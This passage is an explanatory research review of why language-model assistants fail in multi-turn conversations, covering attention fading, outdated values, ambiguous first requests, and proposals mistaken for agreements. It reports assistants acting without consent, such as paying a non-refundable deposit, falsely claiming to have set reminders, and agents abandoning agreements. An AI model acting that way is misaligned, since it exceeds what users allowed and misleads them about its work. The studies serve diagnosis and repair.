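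Newer tests show that models differ in what they get wrong. On Ye and colleagues' benchmark, built from failed conversations with a Chinese chatbot, GPT-5.5 was best at remembering constraints and Claude Opus 4.6 was best at avoiding unwanted actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at remembering constraints but poor at tracking changed values. After a user revised a price several times, it reported one that the user had already replaced. Grok 4.5 scored best on three of the six kinds of failure but did worst on constraints. In the flower task with the cat, it avoided lilies but recommended other toxic flowers.

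### Has the loss shrunk?

The loss has shrunk a lot for code, and it remains large for most of the other original tasks. These are the scores Chen and colleagues report for three 2026 models, with a single message first and the piecemeal condition second:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Math problems | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 | 98 → 56 |
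| Database queries | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 | 93 → 36 |
| Tool calls | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 38 |

For comparison, GPT-4o's score on Python functions fell from 88 to 61 in the original experiment. Companies have put great effort into programming assistants that work over many turns, which may be why the improvement is concentrated in programming.

The low scores on tool calls should be interpreted cautiously, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 56 in the piecemeal condition, higher than all three of these much stronger models. Something other than skill at following a conversation must be affecting the result. One possible explanation is that the benchmark requires every call to appear in the final reply, and Chen and colleagues score only that reply. A model that had already made two calls and then added just the third would fail, although many users would be happy with it.

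Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran all six tasks and included GPT-4o, which makes it possible to compare old and new models under the same conditions. On a 100-point scale, the losses were:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna therefore lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. Comparing losses across studies would be misleading. In the original experiment, GPT-4o lost an average of 28 points over the same six tasks, so changing the set-up made more difference than replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna.

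Other results from 2026 show that some loss remains. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations than its single-turn answers would predict. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models use tools to answer a series of requests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. However, the model that judged the answers couldn't see the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct replies that reused that evidence.

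Companies' own safety reports don't settle the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful or sensitive requests over several turns about as well as Opus 4.8, and it makes a similar comparison between Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. Neither comparison measures how well the models finish a task when the user gives some of the details late.

The loss doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of language models. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a model that learned from its own single-message answers closed 75% to 100% of the gap on the math task. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy drops of up to 65%, which they reduced substantially by training models to keep a short running memory. None of these studies covers the strongest models released in the fall of 2026, which may do better.

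### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, which don't write like real people. For example, the simulated user in Handa and Azad's study has to ask who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* The first message asks only "who married someone", the second adds that the man starred in something, and only the third gives the title, which a real person would probably mention first.

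The simulators mostly do what the researchers intend. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations and judged about 98% valid. The problem is the simulators' instructions, which lead them to give the model one fact at a time until it has everything and hardly ever object to a mistake. Chen and colleagues instruct theirs to ignore anything the assistant has calculated or guessed.

Shaikh and colleagues found in records of real chats that people often do object. If the Lisbon assistant took 2,000 euros to be the budget for each traveler, a real user would probably see the total and write that the figure was for all four. A simulated user might go on to mention vegetarian meals instead. Since moving on can signal acceptance, the assistant then has some reason to keep its wrong assumption, yet the result is scored as the assistant's failure alone. The assistant no longer has that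 reason once a later message states the correct figure, as one eventually does in these tests.

Laban and colleagues think their experiment underestimates the loss in real use, because real conversations are messier and users may never supply a missing fact. In a study they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat included all of it only 34% of the time. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) supports their view. It compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users are poor at reproducing the communication problems that real users cause, which could make test results too optimistic.

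But real users also correct mistakes, which should reduce the loss, and these studies don't show which effect is larger. Some researchers have begun to check simulators against people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people take the simulated user's place in 165 tasks from an existing benchmark and compared them with 31 simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) fits simulators to individual people and tests whether the assistant then succeeds and fails on the same tasks as it did with those people. Researchers could also check the cut-up instructions against people by giving them the complete task and letting them explain it to the assistant in their own way.

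## Is earlier information forgotten, or kept and wrongly applied?

In Laban and colleagues' experiments, every fact the user had given was still in the context window when the model got the answer wrong. Forgetting in such cases could mean that early text loses influence over the output as more text follows, but not that the text is gone, as it can be after compaction. Or early text may keep its influence while the model applies it wrongly, for example by planning with a budget the user has replaced. The two explanations suggest different fixes, because increasing the influence of early text helps only if that text still applies.

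### The case for fading attention

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, components called attention heads assign a weight to every token so far. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to a head's output. The weights in each head add up to 1, so as the conversation grows, more tokens share the same total.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a reason why chatbots stop following their system prompts. They had two copies of one model chat with each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French, for example, and the other to be full of joy. They then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A short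 program scored each answer. For the French prompt, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

In 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Llama also began to follow its partner's instructions, although it had received only the messages written under them. Imitation of the transcript explains this better than fading attention does, since a model that loses its instructions should go back to its default behavior.

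Li and colleagues also tracked how much attention one head in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk a little with every new token. They suggest that a model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representations, while the other party's words bring in unfamiliar material, and they proved a version of this for a simplified model. They also point out that their measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fall together.

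### Split-softmax

If the prompt gets too little attention, one can force the model to give it more. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this while the model is running, with no retraining. Let αᵢ be the weight of token i, and let π be the total weight of the system prompt. The method raises π to a power k between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1:

α′ᵢ = (πᵏ / π) · αᵢ for tokens in the system prompt

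α′ᵢ = ((1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)) · αᵢ for all other tokens

With k = 1 nothing changes, and a smaller k gives a stronger boost. If a 200-token system prompt is followed by ten turns of 400 tokens each, and attention is spread evenly (which real heads don't do), the prompt makes up 200 of 4,200 tokens and gets 4.8% of the attention. With k = 0.5, its share rises to the square root of 0.048, or about 22%.

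| Turns after the system prompt | Prompt's share of attention | Share with split-softmax (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 7% |

The prompt's share of attention still falls, but more slowly. The boost also reduces the attention weight of each token outside the prompt, including those in the user's latest question, by about 18% at ten turns.

Li and colleagues measured this loss in performance with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For a given drop in MMLU accuracy, the model followed its instructions at least as closely with split-softmax as it did when the system prompt was repeated before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late, though repetition takes up space in the context window.

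### What later work found

Xiang (2026) measured the fading more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal states along that text. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in most layers. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves only 20% to 28% of the difference. The difference faded equally fast whether one word of the prompt was replaced or the whole sentence.

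Extra attention to the prompt stopped or reversed the fading, which supports Li and colleagues' view of the cause. A mild boost made models follow instructions more often, but they also echoed the instructions in their replies. In multi-turn conversations, Xiang found only a trend towards better instruction-following. Xiang warns against measuring influence by attention weights alone, because trained models put a lot of weight on tokens that carry no specific content, often the first one.

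The shared text in this experiment had nothing to do with either prompt. In a real chat, the assistant's replies reinforce some instructions. A transcript full of French encourages the model to continue in French, even if the original instruction's influence has faded. An instruction that has no visible effect on most replies, such as a ban on booking without approval, isn't reinforced this way.

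Other researchers have continued to use this account without establishing whether it is correct. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) treats a falling share of attention on the prompt as one of three warning signs that a model is failing, and *Rhea* (2025) presents a method for countering what it calls attention drift and dilution in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still calls attention decay a hypothesis about the cause. The decline may also not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a random process that stays within limits, not as steady decay.

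Some of the clearest evidence against the account comes from models that process sound. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a background noise, such as rain, behind the first message of a spoken conversation and later asked the model which of four sounds it had been. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 70% of the time when asked immediately and 56% of the time in 16-turn conversations. But the model still held some information about the sound. In the 16-turn trials it got wrong, a simple classifier reading its internal activations picked the right sound out of ten 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

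Attention didn't explain the errors. The model made more mistakes in 16-turn conversations than in 4-turn ones, even though it gave the first message more attention relative to the other user messages. Its attention was also spread about equally widely in failed and successful trials. These results may not carry over to ordinary chat, because background noise is very different from a written instruction.

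### What a model still holds when it acts

Dokme and Heck looked for the same pattern in written conversations about hotels, restaurants and other services. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one piece of information from a model's activations. The activations differ at each position in the text, so the researchers could test what a probe can detect at each one. They were most interested in the last position before the model writes a database search, when it has to turn the conversation into an action.

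| What the probe reads | Position in the text | Result across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields the user has restricted, such as price or area | Just before the search | 0.75–0.81 (F1, where 1 is perfect) |
| The exact value | Where the user stated it | 96–99% correct |
| The exact value | Just before the search, three turns later | 18–31% correct |
| The exact value | Just after the researchers supply the field's name | 62–94% correct |

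Shortly before acting, the model has a fairly good record of which fields matter but not of their values. Each value becomes readable once its field's name is in place. This suggests that the model looks up each value in the user's words when it needs it, much as a person might remember that there was a budget and scroll up for the figure.

A model that looks back at earlier turns may retrieve an outdated value if the user has since changed it. Dokme and Heck examined 304 cases in which a user changed a value. Afterwards, a probe could identify the old value where the user had first stated it 87% to 90% of the time, and the new value at its own position 89% to 94% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The old value persists partly because later text cannot alter the activations of earlier text in these models. But at the end of the conversation, when the model acted, a probe reading its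 activations did little better than chance at telling which value was current.

The larger model, Llama 70B, evidently had information about which value applied, in some form that the probe didn't detect. The researchers also wrote pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one applied. Llama 70B chose correctly in both conversations of a pair 72% of the time, while Qwen 7B did so less than 3% of the time.

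### Old values that still pull

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test for use, Dokme and Heck blocked the model's attention to the words in which a user had stated a value at least three turns earlier. The models' accuracy at choosing the right value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking an equally long stretch of other text made almost no difference. The models still depended heavily on the early words, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that earlier information fades, although three turns is a short distance.

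The researchers then asked whether a value loses its influence once the user replaces it. They built 214 pairs of conversations for each model. Both conversations in a pair had the same value in the same place, and only the closing cue differed, so that in one the value still applied and in the other a second value had replaced it. For each conversation H, they calculated how strongly the model favored the first value v₁ over the second value v₂:

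z(H) = log P(v₁ | H) − log P(v₂ | H)

They then masked the words that stated v₁ and measured how far z fell. On average, it fell by 14.66 when v₁ was current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. All eight models showed a larger drop for the current value, so the update did weaken the effect of the old words, though it didn't remove it. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of 6.31 means that the old words had been multiplying the odds of the old value by about 550. Some drop is inevitable when the only mention of a value disappears, so the difference between the two drops is more informative than either drop alone.

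The new value's advantage also faded. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, half showed no clear difference and half depended more on the old mention. An assistant like this could follow a correction at first, then return to the old value a few turns later.

To test whether old mentions cause errors, Dokme and Heck took searches in which a model had used a value that had since been replaced, masked the old mention, and ran the search again. This repaired 17 of 28 errors (61%) by Qwen 7B and 47 of 121 (39%) by Llama 8B. Masking random or unrelated text repaired only 7% to 11%. For these errors, the model had too much access to the earlier conversation.

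### Three ways to leave something out

Using an old value is one kind of error. Models also left out conditions that the user had stated and never withdrawn, and Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions into three kinds. Suppose the Lisbon assistant searches for restaurants and leaves out the vegetarian condition:

- **Structure:** the activations give little sign that diet is a relevant field.
- **Binding:** diet registers as relevant, but the model favors a wrong value for it.
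- **Deployment:** diet registers as relevant and the model favors "vegetarian", yet the search doesn't include it.

The researchers tried a small repair on each kind. They added the name of the missing field to the model's search and let the model fill in the value.

| Kind of omission | Cases in Qwen 7B | Repaired by adding the field's name |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 48% |
| Binding | 38 | 13% |
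| Deployment | 197 | 93% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% |

A one-word reminder nearly always fixed Qwen 7B's omissions in the deployment cases. Llama 8B was harder to repair (49% for deployment, 13% for structure and 4% for binding), but the categories ranked in a similar order. These categories describe measurements rather than separate parts of the model. They depend on where the researchers set their thresholds, and about a third of Qwen's omissions fit none of them.

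These results led to a controller that edits the model's searches. A probe estimates the probability that each field belongs in the search. The controller adds a missing field if its probability is above 0.70 and proposes removing an existing one if its probability is below 0.50. It cancels the removal if the user's words still support the condition. It takes the values for added fields from the user's latest explicit statement rather than from the activations, because the probes read current values poorly.

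Across five models, the share of searches that exactly matched what the user wanted rose from 31.8% to 62.1%. The controller left 96.5% of already correct searches correct. In a separate test on recorded conversations, it restored 83% of the deployment omissions but only 13% of the binding ones, which fits the diagnosis.

The task success rate rose much less, from 0.272 to 0.371. It would have reached only 0.423 even if the searches had been built from the correct requirements, so most of the remaining failures came from other parts of the system. The test conditions also favored the controller, because each conversation concerned a single service with a known list of fields and the users were simulated.

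### A first guess that survives correction

Outside such narrow tasks, the assistant may keep applying an earlier interpretation rather than an earlier value. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes something upbeat. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still reads as if it were meant to impress a board.

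To test this, the researchers created 290 writing, planning and coding tasks in which the first request was ambiguous, and gave each to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in several versions. By the end of each version, the models had received the same task-relevant information, and only its order and presentation differed.

| Version | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
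| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

If fading attention were the cause, we would expect, if anything, the reverse of the last two rows. When the ambiguous request comes first, the clarification is more recent and should have more influence. Lin and colleagues think the model commits to one reading too early and then adds the clarification to its answer instead of starting again. They don't rule out other effects of order.

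The problem was worst in coding tasks. When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded in 69% of writing tasks but only 24% of coding tasks, and the judge's score for leftovers from the wrong interpretation was about twice as high for code (0.256 compared with 0.125). A wrong assumption about tone affects some sentences, which the model can rewrite, but a wrong assumption about a function's input can shape the data format and all the code that calls the function. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their work only 86.4% of the time, so they sometimes acknowledged a correction without acting on it.

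However, leftovers were usually slight. When the models worked from the plain transcript, the judge scored only 1.2% of cases at 2 or higher, so leftovers can hardly explain most of the failures on these tasks.

In a further test, the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no leftovers from the earlier assumptions. This fits the idea that the models had been patching old answers, but the follow-up tests of this kind had only about 200 trials in total. Asking the model to keep a record of the task didn't help. When the record allowed only one interpretation, the leftover score rose from 0.177 to 0.295, possibly because writing a guess down made it look settled. Similarly, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled.

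The study covers only two models from one company, and the larger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the outputs of both. Even people find it hard to judge whether code still contains traces of an abandoned idea. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although a judge's general leniency or strictness wouldn't by itself explain why the order mattered.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

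A model can also apply the wrong instruction when two conflict. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the system prompt demands one format and the user another, and the system prompt has the higher authority. In one case, the system prompt requires two paragraphs in capitals and the user asks for one paragraph in lowercase. The table shows how well models followed the rules they should have.

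| Model | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 15% | 31% |
| Llama trained to rank instructions by source | 36% | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75% | 31% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86% | 28% | 26% |

The conflict lowered scores far more than the extra turns did. The ordinary Llama model even scored higher over several turns, perhaps because some of those conversations have the conflict only in an earlier turn. Larger models didn't do better either. Among four Qwen3 models, the smallest (4 billion parameters) scored 12.6% and the largest (32 billion) scored 12.7%.

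Liu and colleagues estimated the influence of each party by deleting everything that party had written and measuring how much the model's prediction for the first token of its reply changed. When the models failed, the user's text tended to have more influence than the system prompt. The user's text being closer to the reply can't be the whole explanation, because it still had more influence in the failed cases when the researchers moved the system prompt to the very end, right before the reply. The researchers call this only an association, since deleting text also changes other things, such as the length of the input.

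The assistant's earlier replies were part of the problem. When the researchers replaced all of them with a neutral sentence offering help, the model followed the system prompt more often. It did so even more often when the replacements were GPT-4o's answers to a version of the user's request without the conflicting demand. The model seems to learn from a transcript where the assistant has already given in to the user, and gives in again. The imitation account explains this result, while neither fading nor confusion over which value is current predicts it.

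The researchers also built a correction that works token by token as the model writes. When a lower-ranking party has more influence than a higher-ranking one, the method compares the predictions the model makes when each party's text is removed, then shifts the output towards the higher-ranking party. This raised Llama's score in conflicts over several turns from 31% to 51% without retraining, so the model had already been able to use the system prompt. With the correction, the model took about twice as long to write.

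### Which failures does each account cover?

Fading attention best fits cases where the assistant gradually stops following a standing instruction and no later message mentions it. In the Lisbon conversation, examples would be the running total the assistant promised and, if the conversation were much longer, the careful planner's manner. Repeating the instruction should help in such cases, and it did in Li and colleagues' tests. Some of Dokme and Heck's structure omissions may also be due to fading attention, since the model showed little sign that the condition mattered. But a probe at one position can't show that the information had faded everywhere.

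Forgetting doesn't explain relapse, such as when an assistant returns to a 2,000 euro budget after the user has lowered it to 1,500. If instructions weakened with age, the assistant should favor the newer figure. It makes this mistake because the old figure is still available and the model doesn't reliably treat it as replaced. Age also doesn't explain why a model keeps its first interpretation after being corrected, or why it follows the user over a system prompt placed closest to the reply.

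The assistant may have suggested the steakhouse because the vegetarian condition had lost its influence by turn 6, or because the model kept the condition but left it out of the search. To tell which, a developer would need something like Dokme and Heck's probes, or could at least name the missing field and check whether the model returns the right value. Without such a test, "kept and wrongly applied" is too easy a conclusion, because it could describe almost any failure in which the text was still in the context window.

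A model can only use a value from earlier in the transcript through attention, so both accounts involve attention, whether the early text gets too little weight overall or the wrong part of it gets too much. The distinction still matters when fixing an assistant, because boosting everything the user wrote early on might bring back the vegetarian meals but would also strengthen the old budget.

Neither account covers the hotel booking, where the assistant's mistake was about whether the user had accepted its offer.

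## Can an assistant tell what was agreed from what was merely proposed?

The Lisbon assistant booked hotels because it had offered to and the user hadn't objected. To test whether models confuse an offer with an agreement, researchers need conversations that contain the same offer and differ only in how the user responds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a large set of these for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, to test an ability they call "Grounding Awareness". Their experiment is the most direct test of grounding theory on current models.

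### One invitation, five histories

In one scenario, Marta from painting class invites the user to an open house. The assistant says it will accept, and will from now on accept any invitation when the user's calendar is free. Months later, Kevin from work invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The right response depends on what followed the assistant's proposal.

| Version | What followed the proposal | What to do about Kevin's invitation |
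|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The user makes it the default | Accept it |
| Ignored | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask the user |
| Limited | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class | Ask the user |
| Revised | The user agrees, then later wants to be asked first | Ask the user |
| Absent | The assistant never made the proposal | (baseline for comparison) |

The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios, which gives 800 tests. Each history covers 18 sessions over several months in the life of an invented user.

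Their main score, sensitivity, compares the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario. For each version, let s be 1 if the assistant does the right thing and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a pair is s(accepted) × s(ignored), and sensitivity is the average over all pairs. An assistant that accepts Kevin's invitation in both versions gets 1 × 0 = 0, and one that asks in both gets 0 × 1 = 0. Only an assistant that accepts in the first version and asks in the second gets 1 × 1 = 1.

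An assistant that tossed a coin each time would average ½ × ½ = 0.25. With the full history in their input, all four models scored lower, from 0.03 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.14 for Qwen3.8 Flash. They scored this low because they usually did the same thing in both versions of a pair, which is right in one and wrong in the other. By contrast, two human annotators judging what the assistant should do chose immediate action 83 percentage points more often after acceptance than after silence.

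Models also had trouble with limits on what the user had agreed to. In another scenario, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls, and the user agrees "for calls with Leah only". All four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three of them also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

### The evidence was there

With the full history, 71% of the errors happened even though a separate check could recover the user's response from the text. Fading attention is a poor explanation, because the proposal and the user's response are adjacent and equally old. Models also carried out the proposed action 23 to 44 percentage points more often when the user had ignored the proposal than when the assistant had never made it.

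Imitation could explain this result. A model that continues the pattern of the transcript will tend to do what the assistant said it would do, whatever the user replied. Grounding theory identifies the missing step, checking whether the user accepted the proposal, but doesn't explain why the model skips it.

Reminding a model of a proposal can make it more likely to act without the user's agreement. In one scenario, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically, but the user never agreed. Later, a site came up that required a $95 non-refundable deposit. Three models working from a memory system's notes asked before booking. When the researchers added the old suggestion to the notes, all three booked the site. When they also added that the user had never accepted it, two of the three went back to asking.

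The researchers then tested whether DeepSeek-Flash did better when it could reason at length before acting. The table shows its sensitivity.

| What the model receives | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| The assistant's proposals only | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Proposals labeled as accepted or not | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Reasoning helped most when the labels were already provided. The model could act on an agreement that someone else had identified, but it seldom identified one from the conversation. The researchers tested reasoning only with DeepSeek, and the labels hardly helped Gemini.

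### How a suggestion becomes a preference

Many personal assistants work from notes that a memory system extracts from each session, instead of rereading months of conversation. Extracting these notes is another step where the difference between an offer and an agreement can be lost.

In one conversation history, the assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user replies by asking when their passport expires. The memory system LangMem then stores a note that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wants another audiobook, all four models apply this supposed preference without confirming it, and Qwen's reply attributes it to the user.

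Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents that manage their own memory. The agents kept 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals, depending on the agent and the model running it, and recorded 86% to 100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. In a later session, the agent cannot distinguish such a note from a real instruction.

Another system, A-Mem, lost the agreement at a different stage, retrieval. It stored the original messages, and the user's response was recoverable from storage in 94% of pairs. But it searches its notes by topic, and a short reply such as "sure, do that" has no topic to match. For every pair, the retrieved notes failed to show whether the user had agreed.

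With Qwen, memory made Hermes act on ignored proposals 14 points more often but reduced needless requests for confirmation by 24 points, so turning memory off isn't an obvious solution.

### A ledger of agreements

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing assistant without retraining it. It has three parts:

- **A ledger.** After each session, a language model updates a list of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, its limits, the supporting dialogue and its status (confirmed, limited, pending, revised or rejected). The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.
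- **A gate.** Before the assistant does anything with outside effects, such as sending a message or paying, its model finds the relevant entry. Fixed rules then let the action through or make the assistant ask first.
- **A check of the original conversation.** If the gate lets an action through, the system looks up six related exchanges, in case the ledger missed a proposal or a revision.

Because a language model fills in the ledger, nobody has to predict what the offers will be about, the way designers had to with the slots in older dialogue systems.

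With the full history available, the Grounding Layer raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49. In cases where the two models should have asked permission, the share in which they acted without it fell from about half to about one in eight. Even with the layer, they got roughly half of the pairs wrong.

The ledger accounts for only part of the improvement. A control condition gave the assistant the same rules and access to the same dialogue but no ledger. DeepSeek scored 0.21 with a memory system called MemOS alone, 0.27 in the control and 0.44 with the full layer. Qwen scored 0.13, 0.36 and 0.41, and the difference between its last two scores could be due to chance. Most of Qwen's gain may have come from being made to check before acting. The test also favored the layer, because the ledger's categories closely match the ones the researchers used to build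 the benchmark.

### When the user simply carries on

All four models in the main experiment are small, fast versions, so larger ones may do better. The histories are also tidier than real conversations. In the ignored version, the user changes the subject completely, and the researchers removed any reply that built on the proposal, even if only through a word like "also".

Real users are rarely so clear. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by assistants in a sample of WildChat conversations and classified how users responded:

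| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Carries on with the proposed activity without explicitly agreeing | 41.3% |
| Doesn't take it up | 24.3% |
| Changes it | 21.5% |
| Explicitly accepts | 7.3% |
| Rejects it | 3.5% |
| Accepts it within limits | 2.0% |

An assistant that waited for an explicit yes would therefore miss most acceptances. But a user who carries on without objecting may be agreeing only to the immediate step. In one test history, the assistant proposes signing the user up for in-person sessions as a standing rule, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user seems to be accepting this session, but not every future one.

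The researchers put replies like this into 40 of their scenarios and tested DeepSeek-Flash with the full history and three memory systems. On average, the model later acted without asking in 43% of cases after the user had explicitly accepted the proposal, 31% after the user had merely carried on, and 31% after the user had ignored it. There is no single correct rate for cases where the user merely carried on, but the model treated going along with a proposal the same as ignoring it.

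The Lisbon user's request for a dinner is a hard case of this kind because it follows up on the travel plan but not on the offer to book hotels. Some human annotators thought an assistant could act on an unconfirmed proposal if it disclosed the assumption. When the researchers allowed this, Hermes's sensitivity with Qwen rose from 0.21 to 0.37. That standard is more suitable for suggesting a restaurant than for paying a non-refundable deposit.

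### Promises that nothing can carry out

An assistant's offers and promises also commit the assistant, sometimes to things it could never do. A chat model runs only when the software sends it a message, so an assistant with no scheduling tool can't keep a promise to remind someone tomorrow morning. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises like this, which nothing in the assistant's tools or software can carry out. The assistant may lack the means (emailing a summary with no email tool), may not be running at the right time, or may promise something on another person's behalf ("a colleague will call you back").

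In one study, models received 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. Most failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have already done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, though it also judged all the replies, including its own.

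The 45.9% figure is probably somewhat high. The automatic judge tended to count honest refusals as empty promises, and correcting for that alone gives at least 31.5%. Also, about half of the requests were written for the test, and these produced more failures than those taken from real voice commands.

Even with a scheduler available, the open models failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked for a detail, such as what time to send the reminder. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The table shows the change each made, in percentage points.

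| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of doable requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the tool or admit that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting makes a reply honest but doesn't set the reminder. The user at least knows to set one themselves.

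The Lisbon assistant's promise of a running total isn't empty in this sense, because it applies when the user next asks for a change, and the assistant will be active then. If it leaves out the total, it has broken a promise it could have kept.

### Promises that the assistant could keep

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested promises of this second kind in simulated team chats. An assistant promises a colleague, Alice, that it will book a room called Maple once the agenda is final. Alice can release the assistant from the promise because it owes her the booking, and so can anyone she names.

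Small models often kept promises they should have dropped. Qwen3.5-9B carried out a request in 69% of runs after the person who made it had canceled it. Typically, it acknowledged the cancellation, then booked a room anyway a few turns later when the agenda was ready. Larger models tended to drop promises they should have kept. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never carried out a canceled promise, but they dropped a valid one in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague other than the requester told them to.

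The larger models were less likely to drop a promise on someone else's word when told that it belongs to the person it was made to. The small models still carried out canceled promises about as often with that information as without it. Of the kinds of information the researchers supplied, only a statement of whether the promise was still in force reduced this error. DeepSeek similarly needed the current status spelled out when it was given labeled proposals.

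In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of AI agents make agreements about a shared supply of resources. Each agent had private projects, such as one that needed three units of wood and two of stone and was worth 50 points. The agents could send up to five messages each before placing their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither agent got anything.

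The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information. When the agents' goals conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. But a judge model flagged an agent for abandoning an agreement in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the orders exceeded the supply.

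Some agents abandoned a division of resources that they had proposed. In their private notes, they calculated a new order from scratch without mentioning the proposal. Others had an agreement and then switched to a plan that gave them more. These agents may have acted out of self-interest rather than lost track of the agreement, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

Missing information wasn't the main cause of abandoned agreements. When the researchers revealed both agents' projects at the start for one pair of models, rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. These figures are rough because the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human ones. Still, two agents can understand each other almost perfectly and then not do what they agreed. Clark and Schaefer's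 model is mostly about understanding, so it doesn't explain this failure by itself.

### Can a model hold a commitment at all?

One could object that a language model can't break a promise because it never really makes one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, support this view with the example of a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones without ever choosing, so many objects remain possible until the end. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which the object also emerges from the questions.

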